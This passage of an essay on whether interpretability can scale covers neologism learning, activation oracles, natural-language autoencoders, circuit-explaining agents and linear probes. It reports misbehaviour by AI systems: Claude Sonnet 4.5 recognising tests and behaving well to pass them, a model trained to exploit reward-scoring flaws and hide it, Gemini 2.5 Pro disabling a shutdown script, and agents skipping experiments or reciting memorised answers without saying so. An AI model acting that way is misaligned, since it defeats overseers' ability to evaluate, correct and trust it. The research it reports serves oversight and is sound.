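The grandmasters already shared a detailed vocabulary for discussing chess. In other subjects, people may have no convenient way to refer to a model's concept even after they start to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words that people and models can both use.

They consider the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can stand in for a new word. They accept that such a description may exist but reply that it would be too cumbersome to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to discuss houseboats and courthouses. An unfamiliar word can also remind researchers to check what a neuron represents. If they label it "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment.

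To teach a model a new word, researchers add a token to its vocabulary. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the new one starts as a random list or a copy of an existing word's embedding. The researchers put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each request with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected one that does not. Training then adjusts only the new embedding:

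$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

*E*<sub>*w*</sub> is the embedding of the new word, *x* is the request, *y*<sub>*c*</sub> and *y*<sub>*r*</sub> are the chosen and rejected answers, and the loss *L* falls as the model favours the chosen answer more. The rest of the model stays fixed, so its behaviour doesn't change unless someone uses the word.

In one early test, researchers asked Gemma, a Google language model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so its average chance of finding a randomly chosen number was about 20 percent even after 100 guesses. Random guessing would reach 69 percent after ten guesses. A new word trained to mean "give a different answer" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

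That word gave the model a human concept. The researchers also made a word for what Gemma itself considers a good answer, training the word on pairs of answers that Gemma had scored high and low. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The researchers had therefore learned something about the model's standards from the word, but its effect was small. Answers to requests for "extremely good" responses averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

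Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, later asked whether a model could explain the new words. They trained words for seven simple concepts on a small version of Gemma 3, each with 2,100 examples. They asked Gemma a dozen questions about each word, and a stronger model condensed the replies into a description. To test these descriptions, and single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested, they put each in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

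The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers each method reproduced. A figure above 100 percent means the method went further than the training answers.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
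| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe them. But a description can work without being a good explanation. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to be either overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused, or unhelpful and brief, perhaps replying with random characters. It made Gemma give bad answers, but a reader might not guess from it that the training examples were simply incorrect.

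The synonyms were less reliable. For the word that increased Gemma's use of "like", its output was "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The researchers had initialized that word's embedding from "single", so the synonyms may reflect the starting point instead of the meaning the word acquired.

Some synonyms worked for no obvious reason. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. People can quickly learn that "lack" makes these models brief without understanding why it does.

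The researchers also trained three new words together, one for short answers, one for answers containing many numbers, and one for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability. The third is the closest to a machine concept, since people have no simple rule for recognising such answers. Gemma produced answers of this third kind 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. The words also worked when combined, though less reliably.

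These experiments show that a short label can control something hard to describe, and that a model can sometimes help explain it. They do not show that people can learn machine-only concepts, because the researchers did not teach anyone the words and then test them on new cases. Most of the words also stood for concepts people already had. Hewitt and colleagues caution that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

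### Edward Witten's concepts

A commenter in an online debate about interpretability raised the harder example of Edward Witten, a theoretical physicist known for his work on string theory. Some of his concepts seem out of reach for most people. If people can't learn another human's concepts, it seems optimistic to expect them to learn those of a more capable machine.

All of Witten's concepts count as "human-understandable" if the term means that at least one person can understand them, since Witten does, but some may not if it means that most people can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *C*<sub>*H*</sub> for a particular interpreter, so a concept could be alien to one person and familiar to another.

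It is also unclear why most people lack these concepts. Very few have spent the years on mathematics and physics that they would need before starting to learn them. Some who tried would fail, but that would not show whether they lacked ability, time or a good teacher. Teaching can improve a great deal. Many teenagers now learn calculus, which only a few mathematicians understood in the late seventeenth century.

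An interpretability team could hire the few people who can learn a difficult concept, just as Schut and colleagues worked with chess grandmasters instead of average players. But if only a handful of people can learn such concepts, they will have less time for each one as the number of concepts grows, and everyone else will have to trust their account of what the model is doing.

Witten's concepts also differ from a model's in ways that make them easier to learn. Witten can answer questions, notice what a student has misunderstood and choose a different example. His concepts build on mathematics that other physicists already know, whereas a model might have developed a long series of new concepts, each built on the one before, which a person would have to learn in order. The chess experiment tested only one step beyond what some of the best players in the world already knew.

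### One concept, a million concepts and predicting effects

The chess experiment suggests that experts can learn some machine-only concepts, but premise 4 is about whether they can learn them fast enough. Suppose that 1 percent of the 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were machine-only concepts, and that an expert could learn one per working day. Learning all 120,000 would take 480 person-years, so a thousand experts could do it in about six months. If 10 percent were machine-only, the same team would need nearly five years, and developers might have replaced the model by then.

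No single person could learn all of them. Someone who learned one every working day for 40 years would reach only 10,000. A team could divide up the concepts, but a circuit may combine several that different people learned. If each of a thousand experts learned 120 concepts chosen at random, an expert who knew one concept in a circuit would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of knowing any given other concept in it. The team would do better to give related concepts to the same person, but it would first have to find out which ones were related. So even if people could learn every concept in a model, nobody might understand how the model combines them.

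Predicting a concept's effects is much easier than learning the concept. The imagined team with a hundred unfamiliar concepts could predict their effects by ablation alone, and a computer could run the same test on millions of features. Similarly, anyone can use the word "lack" to get a shorter answer from Gemma without learning the concept behind it.

This kind of knowledge is less reliable in new situations, as that team later found. A chess player could memorise AlphaZero's bishop move from one puzzle and repeat it in the same position. To know when a similar move would work elsewhere, the player has to learn something about why it works, so Schut and colleagues used new positions for the final test.

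Even success on new positions doesn't prove that someone has fully learned a concept. A grandmaster might develop a feel for AlphaZero's moves without being able to explain them, as people often recognise a face without being able to say how. An interpretability researcher with similar intuition could make useful predictions about a model, but other people would find it hard to check those predictions or notice where the intuition stopped working, and the researcher would struggle to teach it to other auditors.

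## Using AI systems to interpret AI systems

Part of premise 4 of the argument against scaling is that tools cannot raise human understanding enough to keep up with models. One reply is that the tools may themselves be AI systems. More capable models may be harder to interpret, but they may also be better at interpreting models, so the tools would improve along with the models they study.

Hubinger gave an early version of this reply in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, where he questioned the drop at the end of Olah's interpretability curve. He thought it plausible that with an amplified overseer (a person assisted by AI), interpretability would keep rising or at least plateau at a high level.

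Olah wanted people to do more of the understanding themselves. In his 2021 interview, he said it would be "kind of sad" if neural networks were safe but people lived happily in a world they didn't understand. An AI interpreter could make that outcome more likely if it gave people only its conclusions.

AI interpreters can make interpretability scale only if they improve at least as fast as models get harder to interpret, and if people can trust and use the results.

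### Labelling features automatically

The oldest of these tools uses a language model to describe a feature, then scores the description by how well it predicts the feature's activations on new text. Cunningham and colleagues used this kind of tool on Pythia.

Suppose a feature's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is about 0.97, even though the predictions miss the weak activation on the last token. A description that fits only a feature's strongest responses can therefore score very well.

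Bills and colleagues at OpenAI first automated this procedure in 2023, for neurons in the language model GPT-2. They warned that the score cannot distinguish a description of what a neuron does from a description of something correlated with it, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). For example, if nearly every yellow object in the sample is a lemon, the description "lemons" will score well for a neuron that responds to yellow, but it will fail on texts about canaries.

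Researchers have since moved from neurons to SAE features, and a 2024 paper by Paulo and colleagues is about interpreting millions of them. At the salary assumed earlier, paying people to spend a minute on each of the 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $10 million. If an automatic label cost one cent, labeling the whole dictionary would cost $120,000.

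Automatic labelling is therefore a good way to handle the large number of features only if the labels are right and the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with nearly random directions scored almost as well on this kind of test as fully trained SAEs.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to take another model's activations and a question as input, and to answer in words. It works without a dictionary of features.

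Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, one for each activation vector they wanted to ask about. After the oracle's second layer, they added the vector to the oracle's own activity at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the oracle's activity and *v* is the vector from the model under study. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so vectors from different layers all have a suitable strength.

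The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about an instruction given to the model under study, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. These prediction examples need no human labels, so any text can supply them. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with eight billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

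The researchers then tested the oracles on information that was missing from the text. They used 20 versions of a Google model that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. With a larger model that followed hidden coded instructions, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent.

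In another test, researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model's oracle only the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". Asked for facts such as a person's favourite food, the oracles for three open-weights models were right about 14 percent of the time, while the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. Open-weights models without oracle training scored about 5 percent.

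These results show that oracles can extract information that is not in the input text, but a single answer is not reliable. Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracle often guesses wrong, and they did not train it to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes a later test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A partial remedy from the same paper is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough.

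Researchers have tried other designs. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds a stage that people can inspect. An encoder compresses the activations into a small number of active concepts, which a decoder has to use to predict the text that follows. The training data is ordinary web text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that receives activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. More than a third of the oracle's training data is about the model's user.

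### Natural-language autoencoders

Users of an oracle have to know what to ask, but natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) produce a description without being asked a question. They resemble SAEs, except that they use English text instead of a list of active features.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

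$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{E\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

*h* is the original vector, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *h̄* is the average vector. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description helped no more than always guessing the average.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore began by training it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

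To test whether a description was connected to the model's behaviour, the researchers edited it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activity. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

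A harder test was an auditing game, in which one researcher secretly modifies a network and another uses interpretability tools to work out the change. Olah's team had used an early form of the game by 2019. In this version, Anthropic researchers had trained a Claude 3.5 Haiku model to exploit known flaws in the software that scores AI answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent acted as the auditor. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor with an NLA found the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the model's training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

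NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, an NLA named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as training continued.

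In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the autoencoders' descriptions of a model's activity substantially more accurate. Near the end of training, they added a reward for claims that another language model judged true and a penalty for claims it judged false. However, the descriptions became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the model's activity. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

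They also found that better reconstruction does not always mean more useful descriptions. All their test scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing the method behind a maths answer or the period in which a passage was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

Another of their results supports the use of AI interpreters. Qwen3-8B, an open-weights model, was usually more accurate at inferring facts such as a writer's native language when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the writer's text. Its activations therefore contained information that it did not use when asked directly.

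### Whether the tools keep pace

There is little evidence on whether NLAs get better as models do. The NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed less of the variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests for information the researchers expected to find. The test results fit the idea that stronger models make better interpreters. However, the three NLAs had different amounts of training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that differences between the models make the comparison hard to interpret.

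The computation needed to read activations is easier to project. The verbalizer is the same size as the model it reads, and it writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer's activity at every token takes roughly 500 times as much computation as running the model. The ratio would be the same for a model ten times as large. An auditor who read only one token in 500 would still roughly double the total computation.

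Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well for passages in which a model was making up information, because the signal was present throughout the passage, but badly for secret words, which showed up mainly at one point in the transcript. Averaging to reduce the amount of reading can therefore miss brief signals that an auditor might be looking for.

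### Agents that explain circuits

Oracles and NLAs report what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. Explaining the computation requires circuit analysis. Researchers have begun to give that work to AI agents, which are language models that can plan experiments, run code and respond to the results.

Programs already do part of the search for circuits. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent that starts with tens of thousands of connections and removes the unnecessary ones until only a small circuit remains. The agent does not interpret what the remaining parts compute.

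Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) automated that interpretation in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already analysed, including one for completing sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. For each component, the agent used about 14 tool calls to propose explanations, choose experiments such as patching, and revise its ideas. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but not consistently. A simpler system, which gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single step, did about as well.

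In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) started with 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting, so they knew the correct explanations. Their agent observed each component, stated a hypothesis, and tested it by intervening on the network, with up to three attempts. The table shows the results with four language models running the agent.

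| Language model | Component type correct | Overall task described correctly | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The components came in only five types, and always guessing the most common one would have been right 44 percent of the time. The agents' written descriptions of components were less accurate than one would expect from the table, with average scores between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1.

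In the cases Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the three strongest models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. The models had more trouble designing tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong and writing working code.

The researchers also tried the agent on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the most tasks correctly in the small networks, got only one right, because it often mistook activity that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Good results on artificial circuits may therefore not carry over to real ones.

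These agents could save researchers much of the labour of manual analysis, but in both studies people still chose the behaviour and supplied the circuit. The circuits in Khan and colleagues' small networks had an average of two components, whereas in Chinchilla it took 45 to account for most of the score for a multiple-choice letter. The results show that tools can do more of the analysis, but not that they can handle much larger circuits.

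### Familiar names for foreign concepts

All these tools use human language to describe what they find. If a model uses a concept that people lack, the tool may give it the nearest familiar name, and people may never notice the difference. For example, a feature might coincide with sarcasm in 95 percent of cases but represent something else. The label "sarcasm" would score well, and the remaining 5 percent would look like noise.

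NLA training makes this more likely. Claude wrote the first summaries under instructions to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'", so the NLA learned its vocabulary from guesses in ordinary English. A penalty then kept its style close to those summaries. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. This shows that a description can carry information to the reconstructor without meaning anything to a person, though garbled text is not evidence of foreign concepts.

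The researchers checked whether the descriptions contained such a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor used was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the reconstructions missed 20 to 40 percent of the variance. Some of that could belong to concepts that the NLA had no words for, or the descriptions may have been too short.

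Šekrst and Geld object more generally that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it explains what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

Šekrst and Geld apply this to an experiment in which Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but usually gave an even one because its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description so that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's internal activity affects the answer, but say it could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, so "belief" may just be the closest human word for it.

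Scoring offers a partial defence. If no human description predicts a feature's activity on new text, the feature gets a low score, and researchers know to look more closely. A low score can have other causes, as with Pythia's features, so it is only a warning sign. Researchers could also give the interpreter new words for machine concepts, as Hewitt and colleagues did with Gemma, but people would still have to learn what the words mean. Automatic interpreters therefore help much more with the large number of concepts than with how foreign some of them are to humans.

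### Checking the interpreter

An AI interpreter is also a neural network that nobody fully understands. If people need a second AI to check the first, and a third to check the second, they are still relying on an AI they don't fully understand.

The errors found so far justify the worry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their NLAs into oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

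An AI agent may give a correct explanation from memory instead of working it out from experiments. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could list the components of the Alice-and-Bob circuit from memory because its training had included the published research, but it never mentioned this while supposedly working the circuit out. To test how much memory mattered, the researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results. The explanations got much worse when noise made up more than about 70 percent of the results, so the agent did not rely on memory alone. With less noise, it's hard to tell whether the agent was remembering the circuit or still finding the pattern in the results.

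The human explanations used to grade AI-generated ones can also be wrong. One published analysis described a component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the component attended most to that token only 42 percent of the time.

The chain of checkers can end with a test that does not depend on any interpreter's opinion. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento". The test would have been just as good if an AI had proposed the explanation. Haklay and colleagues similarly suggest that if an agent claims two attention heads do the same job, researchers can swap the heads' weights and check whether the model's behaviour stays nearly the same.

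But an agent may skip such tests. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 31 of their tasks without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15. In four others it inferred the answer from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It still described the overall task correctly as often as their own agent did. Someone reading only the final answers would not have noticed the difference, so people also need a record of the experiments.

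People can also check a sample of the work. If they examine 1,000 randomly chosen labels and find 50 wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 4 and 6 percent. A billion labels don't require a larger sample than a million, so this checking doesn't get harder as the number of concepts grows. But people must be able to recognise a wrong label, and they may not be able to do so for foreign concepts. A random sample would also probably miss a handful of errors in the features that matter most.

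The hardest case is an interpreter that deliberately misleads people. An NLA starts as a copy of the model it reads, so if that model has learned to deceive, the copy might too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the NLA may still report honestly, because its training rewards a complete description of the activation. This is a reasonable hope, but they don't present it as a result. A developer could instead use an older, better-understood model as the interpreter. That model would be easier to trust but might be less able to understand the newer one, which weakens the claim that interpreters will keep pace with the models they read.

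### Explanations that people never read

Even a correct and well-tested explanation could be too long for people to use. A million pages of accurate circuit descriptions would not help someone who has to decide whether a model is safe. An AI could summarise them, but the summary might leave out the rare exception that matters.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposes using explanations that no human would need to read. A computer would search for a formal mathematical explanation of a network's behaviour, and another program would use it directly. The explanation could be as long as the network itself, and its parts would not need to match any human concept.

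ARC does not require a full proof, which would be out of reach for most behaviour of a large network. It looks for a heuristic argument, which starts by treating quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output only when two internal safeguards both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 cases. If nothing is known to connect them, the estimate is:

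$$P = \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

If the explanation then shows that one feature switches off both safeguards, the estimate could rise to one in 1,000. New information can overturn a heuristic estimate but not a proof.

A program could use such an explanation in two main ways. It could estimate the chance of a failure too rare to appear in testing. It could also monitor a model at work and raise an alarm when a normal-looking answer comes from a different mechanism than usual, even if nobody understands either mechanism.

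This would allow the explanation to use concepts unfamiliar to humans, because a program does not need familiar ones. Finding the explanation would still be difficult. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding even a small circuit can be extremely hard in the worst case. ARC's explanations would not need to be small, but they would have to cover much more.

Whether this still counts as interpretability depends on the definition. A formal explanation could meet all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, none of which requires a human reader. But it would not meet Sharkey and colleagues' standard, which requires people to use their own knowledge of the mechanism, because a person could rely on ARC's alarm without having that knowledge.

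ARC's approach would therefore not refute premise 4, since human understanding would still not have kept up, but it could make the premise matter less for safety. People would still have to tell the program what to look for. Defining an output that contains a stolen password is fairly easy, but defining manipulation of a user in mathematical terms is much harder and may require some of the human understanding that the proposal is meant to avoid.

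## Understanding only the parts that matter

Premise 5 of the argument against scaling is that interpretability succeeds only if people understand most of the model. One reply is that someone checking whether a model deceives its users may not need to understand its concepts of French verbs or London streets. If an auditor needs only the concepts that bear on deception, goals and danger, a model could have a billion others without making the audit much harder.

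The comparison also shows what could go wrong. A blood clot that forms in the leg can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Doctors know to check the leg because anatomists had already mapped the whole body. Interpretability researchers have no such map of a model, so they have to decide which parts matter before they understand the rest.

### Knowing where to look

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its existing alignment tests found no misbehaviour. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent.

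The concept that mattered here was being tested. An auditor who had examined only concepts such as deception or dangerous goals could have concluded that the model was safe. But people know what it is to be tested, so researchers could look for the concept once they suspected it was involved.

A machine-only concept would be harder to find. Suppose a model that handles a company's purchases draws a distinction nobody has named, and overpays one supplier only when that distinction applies. Researchers who came across the feature for this distinction might label it "office supplies" and move on. They could trace the overpayments back to the feature by ablation, even without understanding it, but only if they had already noticed the overpayments. Otherwise, they would have no reason to think the feature mattered.

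In July 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that no field of AI safety can offer certainty that a model isn't deceptive. He thinks a method that finds deceptive models with medium reliability would still be very useful. Wiblin suggested that the uncertainty remains because researchers could understand 90 percent of a model and miss deception in the other 10 percent, or because a new model might deceive people in a way that earlier ones had not.

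### Amodei's target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei set a higher standard. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a checkup highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, but he worried that extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more interpretability research and for export controls on chips to China. He thought the controls could give the United States a lead of a year or two, and so some time to work on interpretability.

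Detecting most problems does not require complete understanding, just as doctors can find disease on a scan without understanding every cell. Amodei's programme was ambitious mainly in how it planned to detect them. He described finding a model's features and then its circuits, which he expected to number in the millions, with software doing more and more of the searching. The dispute with Nanda is largely about whether this mapping is the best way to catch problems.

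### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which it hoped would turn any activation into something people could read. It then compared them with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers record a model's activations on prompts that they have labelled harmful or harmless, and fit a formula that separates the two groups:

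$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the activation vector and *w* is the direction that best separates the labelled examples. The constant *b* sets the threshold, and σ converts the result into a probability. An SAE probe uses the same formula but replaces *h* with the coefficients of a few SAE features.

The team predicted that the SAE version would work better on prompts unlike the training examples, because a classifier built from interpretable parts should be more robust. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was mostly false. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, ordinary probes identified harmful requests with 99.9 percent accuracy, even when the requests used tricks that got past the model's usual refusals.

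Probes also need so little computing power that they can run on every answer a model gives, whereas having another language model read every answer might take 100 times as much. DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2, by contrast, took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3.

This result supports the doctor's reply when auditors know what they are looking for, because the compute needed to run a probe does not depend on how many other concepts a model has. But researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and they cannot label examples of a concept that humans do not have.

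SAEs do not need labels, and the team still considers them powerful for finding things researchers did not expect. For example, it credits them with revealing that models represent whether they know about a person or thing, and with uncovering a hidden goal. The team gave SAEs a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. For the problem of foreignness, finding unexpected features matters more than the comparison in which SAEs did worse.

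### The pragmatic programme

By the time of the interview, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". He had once thought the field had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, but now thought it had a high chance of being a medium one. He wanted to combine it with other safeguards, so that one might catch what another missed.

Wiblin's summary suggests that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would help a lot. At that rate, researchers would miss any given use of a concept 19 percent of the time. If the misses were random, a plan involving five concepts would escape notice only about once in 4,000 times. But the misses might not be random, and if all five concepts were among the 10 percent that researchers never detect, the plan would escape notice every time.

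At the end of 2025 the team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tying research to objective "proxy tasks" that researchers can measure on today's models and that connect to a concrete safety goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest method first and checking after about two weeks whether an approach shows any promise.

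Its own example involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, solving a series of maths problems. The model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers found an explanation without examining any features. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

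That worked because the model wrote down the relevant reasoning. The pragmatic programme doesn't assume the model always will, and it recommends more complicated tools when simple ones fail.

### Replies from the ambitious side

One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that people can rarely predict how a major discovery will be useful. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had needed results within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should pursue open-ended science, but its members disagree about how many. They think curiosity already draws more researchers to this work than are needed.

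*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, also objects that researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work but are judged by the same results as people who only test its behaviour. The projects that survive are then the ones that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding. The post gives natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) as an example of work that fails, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

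A case from Nanda's own interview supports this objection. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edit appeared to have changed what the model knew, since it gave directions to the tower that included a train to Rome. But when someone wrote that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The edit had suppressed the old fact instead of replacing it. This matters to a developer who wants to remove knowledge of biological weapons, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to bring back than erased knowledge.

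Nanda's team would answer that this calls for better tests. The team also counts predicting new behaviour as a proxy task, and the question about Obama was such a test.

Proxy tasks tend to favour familiar concepts, since someone has to know the right answer. Researchers can get around this when the outcome is easy to check. For example, Schut and colleagues tested whether grandmasters had learned AlphaZero's concepts by seeing whether they chose its moves, even though nobody could fully describe the concepts.

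### The words a model is ready to say

Researchers could avoid choosing the important concepts in advance if the model itself concentrated them in one place. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that large language models do something like this. The paper comes from Anthropic, and most of its experiments are on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

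Their tool for finding the directions that make a model more likely to say each word, now or later, is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, and theirs records how a small change in one layer affects the last layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> is the activity in layer ℓ at token *t*, and *h*<sub>final,*t'*</sub> is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. If increasing one number in layer ℓ by 0.1 increases a number in the last layer by 0.3, the entry for that pair is 3. *E* is an average over token positions and a thousand short texts. The average removes effects that depend on a particular context and keeps the model's general tendency to produce a given output.

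To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary and so produces a ranked list of words. The J-space is the part of the activation that researchers can build by adding a small number of the words' directions, typically up to 25.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. In other cases, the list included the function of a protein the model had seen only as a sequence of letters, and words for a bug in code it was reading.

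The lists make sense only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end. They are noisy in earlier layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next word.

### Changing what is in the J-space

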